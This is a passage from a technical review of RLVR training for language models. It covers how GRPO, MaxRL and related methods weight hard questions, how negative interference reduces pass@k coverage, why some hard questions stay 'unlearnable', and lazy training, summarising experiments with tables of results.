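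- **Repeated training on GSM8K.** Over 50 passes through the same problems, GRPO and plain policy gradient reached their highest accuracy after about 10 passes and lost a great deal of pass@k. MaxRL was slower at first, overtook them after about 30 passes, and kept its pass@k above the base model's for much of the run.
- **Competition mathematics.** Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on about 50,000 problems with 16 rollouts each. MaxRL's accuracy was similar to or better than GRPO's on four tests. Its pass@k at large *k* was higher than both GRPO's and the base model's in seven of eight combinations of model and test.

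The gain in coverage saves a lot of computing for users who can check answers automatically. According to the workshop version of *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, GRPO needed 2.3 to 7.9 times as many samples as MaxRL for the same coverage with the smaller Qwen3 model, and 7.9 to 19.2 times as many with the larger one. During training, MaxRL also found at least one correct answer to a larger share of the questions, so more questions could contribute to the next update.

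Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to graded scores by treating every possible score as a threshold that a rollout either exceeds or does not. They report that a model trained this way learned to navigate mazes from an initial success rate of 0.01%, where methods that maximise the average score failed. Partial credit probably helps in such cases because even when every rollout fails, some may come closer than others.

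### When extra weight helps

Other experiments suggest that extra weight on hard questions helps mainly when a model initially solves very few questions. Heckel and colleagues compared several weightings on number puzzles, using a Qwen2.5 base model that initially solved about 2.5% of them. Plain policy gradient and GRPO levelled off at about 74% accuracy, while three weightings that favour hard questions reached about 80%. All the methods performed similarly for the first 150 to 200 steps. After that, many hard puzzles remained, and only the weightings that favoured them kept improving. With a Llama base model on GSM8K, the benefit was small.

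The benefit disappeared in two experiments with already fine-tuned models that started at about 30% to 40%. Every method reached roughly the same accuracy on competition mathematics. In one of these runs, almost no questions had low but nonzero success rates by step 90, so the extra weight could have little effect. However, Heckel and colleagues measured only accuracy, and MaxRL's advantage over GRPO was largest in coverage.

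Their theory supports the same conclusion. For a fixed total amount of weight, GRPO's weighting minimises the number of updates a question needs to reach a target success rate. If the sampling needed to find a correct rollout also counts, the best weight is 1/(*p*√(1 − *p*)), which is close to MaxRL's 1/*p* on hard questions.

The two teams disagree about what to do when every rollout is wrong. MaxRL skips the question, which its developers found simpler and more effective. Heckel and colleagues made all the sampled wrong answers less likely, and found on the number puzzles that omitting this update made training less stable and lowered accuracy. But the update doesn't direct the model toward a correct answer. On GSM8K, where almost every group of rollouts was all wrong at first, they had to switch it off for the first 50 to 100 steps.

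Giving hard questions as much weight as possible also has drawbacks. Zheng (2026) points out in *RL2ML* that MaxRL gives the average direction of the correct rollouts the same weight whether it comes from one rollout or many. A single correct rollout can therefore move the model as far as the average of eight, although it is a much less reliable guide and may even be a lucky guess. Zheng considers weights of the form 1/*p*^γ, where γ = 0 is plain policy gradient and γ = 1 is maximum likelihood, and shows mathematically that the best γ depends on the measure of success, how readily each question's success rate responds to a change in the model, and the amount of noise. A user who cares only about accuracy may do better with γ below 1.

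Hernandez and colleagues tested replacing GRPO's advantages with a softmax of the scores, using a temperature to move the weights between those of plain policy gradient and MaxRL. On GSM8K, the share of the gradient from nearly solved questions fell from 36.4% to 10.0%, but accuracy rose only from 73.5% to 75.8%. On Countdown and a set of advanced mathematics problems, the gains were below one point, so GRPO's emphasis on easy questions was evidently not the main limit on accuracy there.

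### Why a weak signal cannot lower a success rate

In the toy model, every mixed group raises a question's success rate and every unanimous group leaves it unchanged. A hard question can therefore take a very long time to improve, but it cannot get worse, whatever weights the algorithm uses. The model also does not cover test questions, because without shared parameters, training could not change the answers to a question outside the training set.

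Yet coverage on test questions does fall in some experiments. The loss is clear in the GSM8K runs with GRPO and plain policy gradient. It is smaller in Yang's four GRPO runs, which each solved 10 to 17 fewer problems out of 3,000 than the base model at 4,096 samples. None of those differences is clearly distinguishable from zero on its own. Where coverage really falls, something must be making correct answers less likely, and the obvious candidate is that an update for one question changes the model's answers to others.

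The MaxRL experiments support this explanation indirectly. The GSM8K runs used the same model and problems and differed only in how the algorithm weighted the rollouts. Changing the weights greatly reduced the loss of coverage. In the toy model, no choice of weights causes any loss, so the weights must have affected coverage through the way questions influence one another. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* suggests that GRPO's growing weight on questions with success rates near 1 may contribute to the loss when a training set contains many easy questions, but it does not test this.

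## How training on one question lowers success on another

A language model uses the same parameters to answer every question, so an update for one question also changes its answers to others. Researchers call this negative interference when it makes correct answers to another question less likely. Unlike a weak training signal, interference can reverse progress on a hard question. Experiments show that training on one question can slow learning on another, but the evidence that interference also causes the loss of coverage after RLVR is mostly correlational.

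### Ray interference

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues studied this problem in *Ray Interference* (2019), years before RLVR. It occurs when a learner shares parameters between tasks and generates its own training data, so that it learns little about tasks it does badly. Such a learner tends to improve on one task at a time and stall before improving on the next.

Their smallest example amounts to two questions with the same two possible answers, A and B. The right answer is A for the first question and B for the second. The model has one parameter for each question and a third that makes A more likely on both, so raising the shared parameter helps with the first question and hurts on the second. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates, plain policy gradient changes the first one at the speed

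d*p*₁/d*t* = 2*p*₁²(1 − *p*₁)² − *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂).

The first term has the same form as the speed of learning when questions share no parameters. The second term is the interference. When *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) is more than twice *p*₁(1 − *p*₁), the interference outweighs the first term and the success rate on the first question falls. Schaul and colleagues call this state "winner-take-all" because only one task improves while the others stall or get worse.

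Suppose the model starts with a success rate of 0.05 on the first question and 0.30 on the second. In a numerical solution of the equations, the first rate falls to about 0.012 while the second climbs to about 0.98. The first rate begins to recover only after that, and it takes roughly nine times as long to reach 0.5 as it would if the model trained on the first question alone.

The stall occurs only when the questions share parameters and the model learns from its own answers. If each question has separate parameters, training on one doesn't affect the others. If a teacher supplies the right answers, the questions still interfere, but those with low success rates produce large updates, so the plateaus disappear. With eight tasks, Schaul and colleagues found that each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. They also caution that many deep reinforcement learning systems show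 no plateaus, perhaps because tasks can also help one another.

In these equations the weaker question always recovers eventually, but a real training run may end before it does. With eight rollouts per group, a drop in the question's success rate from 0.05 to 0.012 cuts the share of its groups that are mixed from 34% to 9%. Interference can therefore turn a hard question into one that rarely contributes to training.

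### Measuring the influence of one question on another

In October 2025, Nguyen and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*. They started from a formula for a single update. Suppose that the model trains on an answer *y* to question *x*. For a small learning rate η, the log-probability of an answer *y*′ to another question *x*′ changes by approximately

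Δ log π(*y*′ | *x*′) ≈ η × *K* × *A*(*x*, *y*),

where π is the model's probability, *A* is the advantage of the answer it trained on, and *K* is the dot product of two gradients:

*K* = ∇log π(*y* | *x*) · ∇log π(*y*′ | *x*′).

*K* is positive if the directions that make the two answers more likely are broadly similar, negative if they are opposed, and zero if training on one answer doesn't change the probability of the other.

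Training on *x* can therefore make a correct answer to *x*′ less likely in two ways. It may reinforce a correct answer to *x* whose gradient conflicts with that of the correct answer to *x*′, or penalise a wrong answer to *x* whose gradient aligns with it. For example, penalising a failed attempt at *x* that used a computer program could make the model less likely to write a program for *x*′, even if a program would work there.

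Computing *K* for every pair of answers would take too much compute, so Nguyen and colleagues measured its effects instead. They had the base model write four answers to each training question and tracked the probability of those answers during training. They measured interference as the average change in the log-probability of the correct answers, with a negative value counting as negative interference. They also averaged the squared change over all the answers, right or wrong, to measure how strongly an update affects material outside its own batch.

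### Falling coverage and growing influence

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 mathematics problems. Each run lasted 500 steps, with eight rollouts per question. They tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH500 and Minerva.

For the smallest model, average accuracy rose steadily, but pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps and continued to fall. Over the same period, updates had a growing effect on answers outside the batch, and the base model's correct answers became steadily less likely. The other two models showed the same trends. After GRPO, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model had lower coverage than the smaller one on three of the four tests.

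To connect the two trends, Nguyen and colleagues compared pairs of checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, from the same run. For each pair, they measured how much less likely the later checkpoint was to write the earlier one's correct answers to test questions. This drop in likelihood correlated strongly with the loss in pass@128 on all four tests.

One explanation for the pattern is that the model samples its own training data. If a question has two correct solutions, the one it samples more often gains probability faster. Penalising a wrong answer also shifts probability to the other answers, mostly to whichever is already most likely, right or wrong. Questions that the base model often solves supply most of the training signal, so interference spreads the methods preferred on those questions to others.

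### How Minerva lost its code-based solutions

The clearest example comes from the Qwen2.5-Math models, which sometimes answer by writing Python code and sometimes by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was initially more accurate on the training questions, AIME and MATH500, but code was more accurate on Minerva. During GRPO training, the models switched almost entirely to ordinary language on all the tests, including Minerva.

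Minerva accuracy still rose, from 16.8% to 24.0% for the smaller Qwen model and from 11.6% to 29.4% for the larger one. But pass@256 fell from 70.7% to 65.1% for the smaller model and from 66.9% to 60.7% for the larger one. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the fall to questions that the base models had solved with code.

The effect on one question can be large. Suppose a model solves a question in 4% of the attempts that use code and in none that use ordinary language. If the base model uses code in half its attempts, its success rate is 2%, and it will almost certainly solve the question at least once in 256 attempts. If training on other questions reduces the use of code to 1% of attempts, the chance of a solution within 256 attempts falls to about 10%, even though the model's code is as good as before. The model's general preference for code or language plays the same role as the shared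 parameter in the two-question example.

The mismatch that Wen and colleagues blamed for their Minerva result could do harm in this way too, if the model switches to the method that suits the training questions.

### Why clipping and KL penalties may not help

GRPO limits how far the model can move partly through clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion (here 20%) in one update. But clipping applies only to tokens in the current batch of rollouts. Nguyen and colleagues found that changes beyond the limit stayed stable on the training batch but grew steadily on answers outside it.

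The usual KL penalty, reverse KL, is an average over the trained model's answers, so answers that the model has stopped writing contribute almost nothing to it. If training reduces the probability of a correct solution from 0.02 to 0.0001, that solution contributes −0.0005 to the reverse KL. Forward KL averages over the base model's answers instead, and the same solution contributes 0.106.

Nguyen and colleagues did not test this argument, because their GRPO runs used no KL penalty. Yue and colleagues found lower pass@128 with such a penalty, which is consistent with the argument but does not show why coverage fell.

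### SELF

Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, SELF, changes GRPO in two ways. Before training on a question, the model answers it once by always choosing the most likely token, and SELF skips the question if that answer is correct. SELF also adds a forward KL penalty, which in practice means some supervised training on the base model's answers. Generating the extra answer takes time, but the model then trains on fewer questions, so the total training time is about the same.

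The table averages the published results over the four tests. Coverage is pass@1,024 for the two AIME tests and pass@256 for the others.

| Model | Accuracy (%): base | GRPO | SELF | Coverage (%): base | GRPO | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 22.5 | 30.1 | 29.1 | 77.5 | 73.0 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.8 | 38.0 | 37.7 | 78.1 | 74.2 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 9.7 | 20.5 | 20.8 | 60.6 | 53.4 | 63.0 |

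SELF had higher coverage than GRPO in all 12 combinations of model and test, and higher coverage than the base model in nine of them. Its accuracy was never more than about two points below GRPO's. It also reduced the measured interference and the effect of updates on answers outside the batch.

Some of the coverage that GRPO lost may have come from lucky guesses. The largest drop was Llama's on AIME 2025, from 48.2% to 25.3%, where its accuracy was below 0.4% both before and after training. A model that guesses less widely will lose coverage there without losing any ability. Lucky guesses are a weaker explanation for the losses on Minerva, because its answers are harder to guess.

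The results for SELF also don't show which of its two changes made the difference, because Nguyen and colleagues did not test either one alone in the results they reported. Skipping easy questions should reduce interference from them, while the supervised training directly preserves the base model's answers, whatever the cause of their decline.

### Methods that the model no longer starts

A model could lose a solution because it no longer starts it or because it can no longer finish it. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, distinguished these causes using Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers. A program can list every valid solution to these puzzles, and they grouped the solutions by first number and operation. For example, a solution that makes 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 can begin with "5 −", "7 ×", "4 ×" or "9 −".

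The researchers followed two training runs of three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, their own with PPO and a public one with GRPO. They sampled 320 answers to each test puzzle.

| Run and step | Accuracy (%) | Pass@256 (%) | Share of all valid solutions found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.1 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |
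| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1 | 75.0 | 46.7 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9 | 62.1 | 26.8 |

These losses are relative to an early stage of training. The PPO model still solved more puzzles at the end than the base model, which rarely produced an answer in a valid format. But at step 275 it solved no puzzles that it hadn't already solved at step 50, and it failed on 33 of the 91 it had solved then, even with 2,048 attempts at each.

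To find where the change occurred, Zhou and Li compared the probabilities that early and late checkpoints gave to each token in valid solutions. In the PPO run, log-probability fell by 4.50 per token up to the first operation and by 0.28 per token after it. In the GRPO run, it fell by 8.08 and 0.71, respectively.

Zhou and Li then supplied the opening, for example by making the answer begin "Let me try: 4 ×". At step 275, the PPO model completed a solution with a chosen opening in 1.8% of attempts on its own and in 21.2% when given the opening. With the same help at step 50, it had succeeded in only 11.3% of attempts, so its ability to finish had improved. Another 28 openings had led to a solution at step 50 but never did at step 275. When given these openings, the step-275 model succeeded 52.9% of the time, about as often as the step-50 model.

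Part of this narrowing can happen without interference between questions. On a single puzzle, an opening that succeeds less often than the others loses probability, even if it sometimes works, and the model then has fewer chances to learn from it. But the test puzzles were not in the training set, so the model must have carried its preferences over from other puzzles. At the same points in its attempts, the model's probability of dividing next fell from 9.4% to 2.5% during the PPO run, and its probability of multiplying next fell from 0.6% to 0.1%. A general habit of avoiding these operations would hurt most on puzzles that must begin with one of them, much as the move away from code hurt performance on Minerva.

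The pattern is weaker in longer problems and does not appear after every kind of training. Zhou and Li tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on six mathematics tests. RLVR made the first calculation much less varied, but pass@64 stayed about the same. When they supplied first calculations that the base model had found and the trained model had dropped, the trained model completed the solutions correctly 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH500. In longer solutions, however, mistakes after the first calculation also matter. OLMo-3, which had already gone through two stages of fine-tuning, kept most of its variety during RLVR, and its pass@64 rose from 78.4% to 82.8%.

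### Correlation and cause

Nguyen and colleagues' correlation is limited evidence that interference causes loss of coverage. Both grow during training, and any two quantities that grow during training will correlate across checkpoints. Their measure of interference also overlaps with loss of coverage, because a model that becomes less likely to write its earlier correct answers will often solve fewer questions. Finally, the measure does not identify which training question caused a change.

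The measure can also indicate harm where there is none. Suppose a question has two correct solutions, each with a probability of 0.2, and training changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.01. The success rate rises from 0.40 to 0.91, but the average log-probability of the two solutions falls from −1.6 to −2.4.

The scoring in their experiment may be another cause. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer in the required box lost 0.5, and a wrong answer without a box lost 1. When every rollout for a question was wrong, the scores could still differ, and GRPO would then reinforce the wrong answers that used the box. This could lower success on a hard question without any influence from other questions. It would also fit the repeated, properly formatted wrong answers that Yang observed on lost questions. Giving all wrong answers the same score would test this explanation.

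Experiments that change the training questions give better evidence of cause. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (*POPE*, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 problems, each of which it had failed in all 128 attempts, both with and without easier problems that it solved about 30% of the time.

| Training problems | Accuracy on hard problems (%) | Pass@16 on hard problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6 | 7.4 |
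| 256 hard | 13.6 | 32.9 |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 |
| 256 hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 |

Adding easy problems reduced progress on the hard ones. Some of the effect may be dilution, because a model trained on a mixture for the same number of steps sees each hard problem less often. Qu and colleagues do not report correcting for this. Dilution alone would not explain why progress on the hard problems levelled off early in the mixed run but continued in the run without easy problems.

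A smaller experiment avoids the problem of dilution. Qu and colleagues trained the model on one hard problem together with one easy problem, either closely related to the hard one or unrelated. The two easy problems were about equally difficult for the base model. Adding the related problem slightly sped up learning on the hard one at first, while adding the unrelated problem made learning much slower than training on the hard problem alone. The choice of easy problem therefore mattered, as the influence formula predicts. But this result comes from a single set of problems, and the experiments show slower improvement on hard problems, not a decline below the base model.

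Training on hard questions can also lower success on easier ones. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that training to maximise pass@k can lower accuracy. Such training gives more weight to questions with low success rates, and if their updates conflict with those for other questions, average accuracy falls. So this kind of interference is probably not specific to easy questions. Any questions that dominate the updates can lower success on the rest, and in ordinary GRPO hard questions rarely dominate.

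Interference can be hard to detect directly. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) compared gradients for mathematics and question answering over the whole model and found them almost unrelated throughout training, yet performance in mathematics later dropped. Averaging over the whole model could hide a conflict confined to a small part of it. Interference also does not explain every hard question that fails to improve. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) found little conflict between the gradients of right and wrong rollouts on questions that stayed unlearned.

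## Hard questions that stay unlearned despite correct answers

If a model sometimes answers a hard question correctly, a weak training signal should slow its progress on that question but not stop it. In 2026, Chen and colleagues at New York University reported that models hardly improve on many hard questions despite producing correct rollouts for them during training. They called these questions unlearnable, rejected the usual explanations, and concluded that the model represents such questions badly from the start. A replication later that year found that models do improve on these questions, about a third as fast as on other hard questions, and that the evidence about representations is weaker than it looked. Chen and colleagues' finding that correct answers to hard questions often rest on faulty reasoning has better support.

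### Which questions count as unlearnable

Chen and colleagues call a question hard if the model's initial success rate on it is below 10%, and easy otherwise. They call a hard question unlearnable if the model produces at least one correct rollout for it during training but its success rate on the question is still below 10% when validation accuracy has levelled off. They estimate this final rate from 32 answers. They trained three models with GRPO, using eight rollouts per question and skipping groups whose rollouts were all correct or all incorrect.

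To reduce noise, they trained each model three times and counted a question as unlearnable or learnable only if all three runs agreed. The last column of the table includes every question that had no correct rollout in any of the three runs. All figures are shares of the hard questions.

| Model | Training questions | Unlearnable (%) | Learnable (%) | No correct rollout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
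| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MATH, levels 1–4 | 30.2 | 25.6 | 23.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH, levels 3–5 | 21.9 | 31.6 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | DeepScaleR | 16.7 | 14.2 | 47.2 |

The rows do not add up to 100% because the remaining 9% to 22% of hard questions ended above the threshold in some runs and below it in others.

The 10% threshold is arbitrary, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A question that rises from 1% to 8% still counts as unlearnable, although its log-odds rise by about 2.2, more than in any of the groups in Kim and colleagues' data. The label also depends on when training stops. In a footnote, Chen and colleagues report that the success rate on some unlearnable questions jumped during prolonged training while validation performance dropped. The model had probably memorised the answers.

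In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the smallest model, using 1,023 MATH questions and five runs of 120 steps. They followed the 156 questions that Chen and colleagues had published as unlearnable. In the main run, the success rate on these questions rose by 4.2 points per 100 steps, compared with 11.2 points for learnable questions and 38.0 for easy ones. A separate test, with 256 answers per question before and after training, found a larger gain of 12 to 13 points in every run, which puts the group's average above the 10% threshold.

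Chen and colleagues write in their plain-language summary for ICML that the model "never actually learns to solve" such questions, which is too strong, at least for the smallest model. But the exact speeds may not carry over to the original experiment, because 17 of the 47 settings Chakma and colleagues compared were different. The most important difference was a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer instead of 5,120, which affects hard questions more than easy ones.

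The list of unlearnable questions is also unstable. Individual runs classified 145 to 150 of the same 292 candidates as unlearnable, but when Chakma and colleagues applied the published rule for combining runs to all five, only 74 remained. The rule drops a question if it crosses the threshold or produces no correct rollout in any run, so each added run can shorten the list. An alternative rule, which dropped a question for lack of correct rollouts only if all five runs lacked them, kept 228.

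Much of the disagreement comes from sampling. When Chakma and colleagues tested one unchanged model twice, with 32 answers per question each time, the two lists of hard questions shared only 80% of their combined entries. The published rule excluded 218 questions because they had no correct rollouts during training, but the model still solved 116 of them at least once in 128 later attempts.

### The explanations that Chen and colleagues rejected

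Chen and colleagues ran most of their tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B and repeated several on Llama, with similar results. They first tested whether unlearnable questions stay unlearned because they have too few correct rollouts. For each question, they sampled 32 rollouts and trained on eight, always one correct and seven wrong. If none of the 32 was correct, they reused a correct rollout from earlier in training, up to twice. Training this way slowed progress on the learnable questions, but the unlearnable ones still lagged.

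Two stronger measures also failed. Training on the unlearnable questions alone, with 64 rollouts each, brought no meaningful improvement. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers from the larger Qwen2.5-7B, including 200 to unlearnable questions. Success rates rose on the easy and learnable questions, but the unlearnable ones remained resistant. One answer per question is little training data, and Tong and colleagues also found that adding a single answer did little for hard questions, but the same amount was enough to improve results on the learnable questions.

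Signal strength probably still explains part of the difference. In Chakma and colleagues' runs, 32% of the groups for unlearnable questions were mixed, compared with 47% for learnable ones. With eight rollouts per group, those shares correspond to success rates of about 4.7% and 7.6%. In the toy model where questions share no parameters, a question at the lower rate improves roughly 40% to 50% as fast as one at the higher rate. The observed figure was 30% to 38%. This comparison is rough, because success rates vary widely within both the learnable and the unlearnable questions. Signal strength also cannot be the whole explanation, since 35 of the 156 unlearnable questions contributed to at least as many updates as the average learnable question and still improved slowly.

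Chen and colleagues found that neither loosening the clipping limit nor removing the KL penalty helped with unlearnable questions. Clipping and the KL penalty could hold back correct rollouts that were very improbable to begin with, but individual correct rollouts for unlearnable questions were about as probable as those for learnable and easy ones, though there were fewer of them. Clipping also affected all three groups at similar rates.

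Chen and colleagues then looked for interference by comparing the gradients of correct and wrong rollouts, treating opposed gradients as a sign of conflict. At the start of training, these gradients were very similar on all hard questions. They stayed similar on unlearnable questions but came to oppose each other on learnable ones as training went on. Comparing correct rollouts with wrong ones from the whole training set showed no clear difference between learnable and unlearnable questions. They concluded that interference was not the cause.

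That conclusion depends on whether the measured gradients already include the minus sign that GRPO gives to wrong rollouts, which Chen and colleagues' description does not specify. If they do, similar gradients support each other, as Chen and colleagues assume. If they do not, similar gradients largely cancel out, and the result would be evidence that wrong rollouts erase the signal from correct ones.

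The run on unlearnable questions alone is better evidence against interference from easy questions, because progress was still poor without the easy questions. But training on hard questions alone can work better than this, as Qu and colleagues' experiment showed.

### Gradients unlike those of other questions

Unlearnable questions did stand out in their gradients. Chen and colleagues took 100 questions from each group, drew 1,000 rollouts per question from the base model, and averaged the gradients of the correct ones to get one direction per question. They compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

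For the Qwen model, easy questions had similarities above 0.7 with one another. Unlearnable questions had much lower similarities, both with the other groups and among themselves, even after 50 training steps. Training on other questions would therefore help little, and the model would have to learn each unlearnable question almost entirely from its own few correct rollouts. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of "flawed representations", meaning that the model does not encode these questions in a way that connects them to others it can solve.

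To reduce computation, they attached a small adapter, a set of extra parameters with fixed random values, and measured gradients only for those parameters. On the smallest model, the similarities between these gradients correlated closely with those computed from all parameters. They don't report this check for the larger models.

The number of correct rollouts is a more serious problem, because averages over few rollouts are noisier, which makes the gradients look less alike. Chakma and colleagues sampled 200 rollouts per question, of which a median of 8 were correct for unlearnable questions and 65 for easy ones. They therefore repeated the comparison with 11 correct rollouts for every question. The table shows the average similarity within each group.

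| Correct rollouts per question | Unlearnable | Learnable | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All available (medians 16, 18 and 64) | 0.141 | 0.171 | 0.329 |
| 11 for every question | 0.090 | 0.101 | 0.139 |

With equal numbers of rollouts, gradient similarity was 1.5 times as high for easy questions as for unlearnable ones, down from 2.3 times. The two hard groups differed even less, at 0.101 and 0.090. Gradient similarity therefore distinguishes easy questions from hard ones, but in these data it barely distinguishes the hard questions a model learns from those it doesn't. The comparison covers only 28 of 71 unlearnable questions because the others had too few correct rollouts, and the omitted questions may differ more.

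Similarity can also be low because a rollout uses an unusual method, even if its reasoning is sound. Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, compared correct rollouts with expert solutions to the same six problems. Rollouts that used the expert's method had an average similarity of 0.45, while those that used a different correct method averaged 0.13. These numbers are not comparable with those above because they cover only the model's output layer.

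### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini score the reasoning in rollouts with correct final answers, on a scale from 0 to 5. Before training, the scores were substantially lower for unlearnable questions than for learnable ones. The gap then widened because reasoning improved early in training on the learnable questions but not on many of the unlearnable ones.

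One low-scoring example concerns a babysitter whose hourly pay rises from $1 to $6 and then starts again at $1. The question asks for the total after 39 hours, which is $132. The model incorrectly added up the first eight hours as $22, then added two invented payments of $11 to get $44. It multiplied this by three without justification and reached the correct answer of $132.

GRPO rewards a rollout that reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning as fully as one with sound reasoning, and reinforces it most strongly when it is the only correct rollout in its group. But the flawed steps will rarely lead to the right answer on another question, or even on the next attempt at the same one, so the model learns little that it can reuse.

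Chance successes are common enough to matter on MATH. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, sorted the MATH training questions by type of answer and found that 56% had answers from a small or fairly small set. For 24%, the answer was a whole number between −10 and 10, which a uniform random guess would match 4.8% of the time. A model that only guessed on such a question would produce a correct rollout in about a third of its groups of eight, while its success rate stayed below 10%. The question would therefore meet the definition of unlearnable without any sound reasoning behind the correct answers. However, guessable answers were most common at the easiest level of MATH (69%) and least common at the hardest (46%), so guessing alone would not produce this pattern specifically on hard questions.

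The same team tried a version of GRPO that gives every correct rollout the same weight, however rare it is. A model with 0.5 billion parameters trained this way averaged 36.6% accuracy on eight tests, compared with 34.2% for ordinary GRPO. Nearly all of the gain came from tests with few possible answers, such as multiple choice, and accuracy on MATH500 fell by three points. Giving rare successes extra weight can help a model learn hard questions, so it seems to do harm mainly where answers are easy to guess.

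Faulty reasoning is also widespread in larger models. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-32B as a judge and found reasoning errors in 20% to 40% of the rollouts that reached the correct answer, across three models. The errors were most common on questions with low success rates. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its accuracy rose, but the share of correct rollouts with faulty reasoning stayed at about 30%. Treating those rollouts as wrong slowed progress at first but later led to higher accuracy on AIME 2024. They infer that rollouts with flawed reasoning help a model that cannot yet produce sound ones and hold it back once it can. On that view, discarding these rollouts could remove most of the training signal from a hard question.

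Taşaltı and colleagues showed that language models are unreliable judges of reasoning, but human readers have found similar rates of spurious reasoning. In a blind audit for *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026), people checked 100 problems that a GRPO-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters had answered correctly. They judged the reasoning spurious in 32% of cases, compared with 18% for the paper's proposed method, which also takes agreement between rollouts into account.

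None of this proves that faulty reasoning keeps the model from improving on unlearnable questions. Chakma and colleagues could not test the idea because they had not stored the answers written during training. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment suggests that faulty reasoning is not the whole explanation. The answers from Qwen2.5-7B were probably sounder than the small model's own, but the small model still learned little from them, perhaps because it lacked the knowledge or skills to follow them.

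### Attempts at repair

If training on other questions does too little to help the model with unlearnable ones, adding closely related questions might help more. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 write five similar problems for each unlearnable question and break the question down into subproblems, with Gemini 2.5 Pro checking the answers. The model learned the subproblems faster than it had learned the original learnable questions, but this hardly helped with the unlearnable ones. Success on those rose slightly after 60 steps, but pass@16 on the validation questions had already been falling for a while, so the improvement was probably overfitting.

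The gradients of the new problems were often unlike those of the originals, even when little more than the numbers had changed. One original problem was to find the positive integer *x* for which *x*(*x* + 1)(*x* + 2)(*x* + 3) + 1 = 379². Its variants replaced 379 with numbers such as 991 and 701, yet their gradient similarity with the original was only 0.30. Some of this dissimilarity may again come from averaging over few correct rollouts.

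Adding the unlearnable questions later in training did not help either. Chen and colleagues first trained the model without them until it stopped improving, then added them along with an equal number of questions from the first stage. Neither the success rate nor the reasoning quality on the unlearnable questions improved, and validation accuracy dropped when the second stage began.

The only change that raised gradient similarity was mid-training, a stage after pretraining and before reinforcement learning or other fine-tuning, in which a model trains on billions of tokens of selected text. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, then on 20 billion tokens that included worked solutions. Ordinary reinforcement learning had improved Llama-3.2-3B only marginally, but after mid-training and reinforcement learning,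 the Llama models performed about as well as Qwen2.5 models of the same size.

Chen and colleagues compared two of these mid-trained models with the original Llama-3.2-3B and found that the gradients of hard questions were more similar to those of other questions. They mention only the last 20 billion tokens, which understates the models' extra training. They also did not report running reinforcement learning on the models to count the questions that remained unlearnable. Mid-training improves a model's mathematical ability, so the mid-trained models probably produce more correct rollouts per question, which would raise the measured similarity even if their representations had not changed.

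## Training only on easy questions and only on hard ones

Researchers can test what hard questions contribute by training one copy of a model only on hard questions and another only on easy ones. Papers define "hard" differently, and some measure accuracy while others measure coverage, so their results can seem to contradict one another. Some conclude that hard questions produce nearly all the improvement, others that a small model can do without them. When the model can sometimes solve the hard questions, training on them alone usually preserves coverage better than training on easy ones. Questions that it almost never solves add little accuracy in a short run and can do harm. A long run on hard questions alone makes the model worse at easy ones.

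In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), Nguyen and colleagues compare how training only on easy questions and training only on hard ones affect coverage. They also propose that performance on hard questions improves slowly because RLVR leaves the model's internal representations almost unchanged.

### Lazy training

Training is "lazy" if the model stays so close to its starting point that a linear approximation predicts its outputs. Let *f*(*x*; θ) be the score that a model with parameters θ gives to a possible next token after the text *x*, and let θ₀ be the parameters before training. Then

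*f*(*x*; θ) ≈ *f*(*x*; θ₀) + ∇*f*(*x*; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The gradient in this formula comes from the base model and is a fixed description of *x*. Lazy training only changes how much weight the model puts on each part of that description. Training that changes the description itself is called feature learning.

In lazy training, the dot products between different questions' gradients, which determine how training on one question affects another, keep the values they had in the base model. If a question's gradient is unlike all the others, training on the other questions would therefore not improve the model's performance on it, however long the training lasts.

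Nguyen and colleagues tested whether RLVR is lazy by building a linear version of each of six public models and comparing its next-token probabilities with those of the real model. They measured the difference with the KL divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

| Trained model | Starting model | Training | KL divergence | Unchanged parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
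| DeepScaleR-1.5B | DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-1.5B | RLVR | 0.06 | 53.8 |
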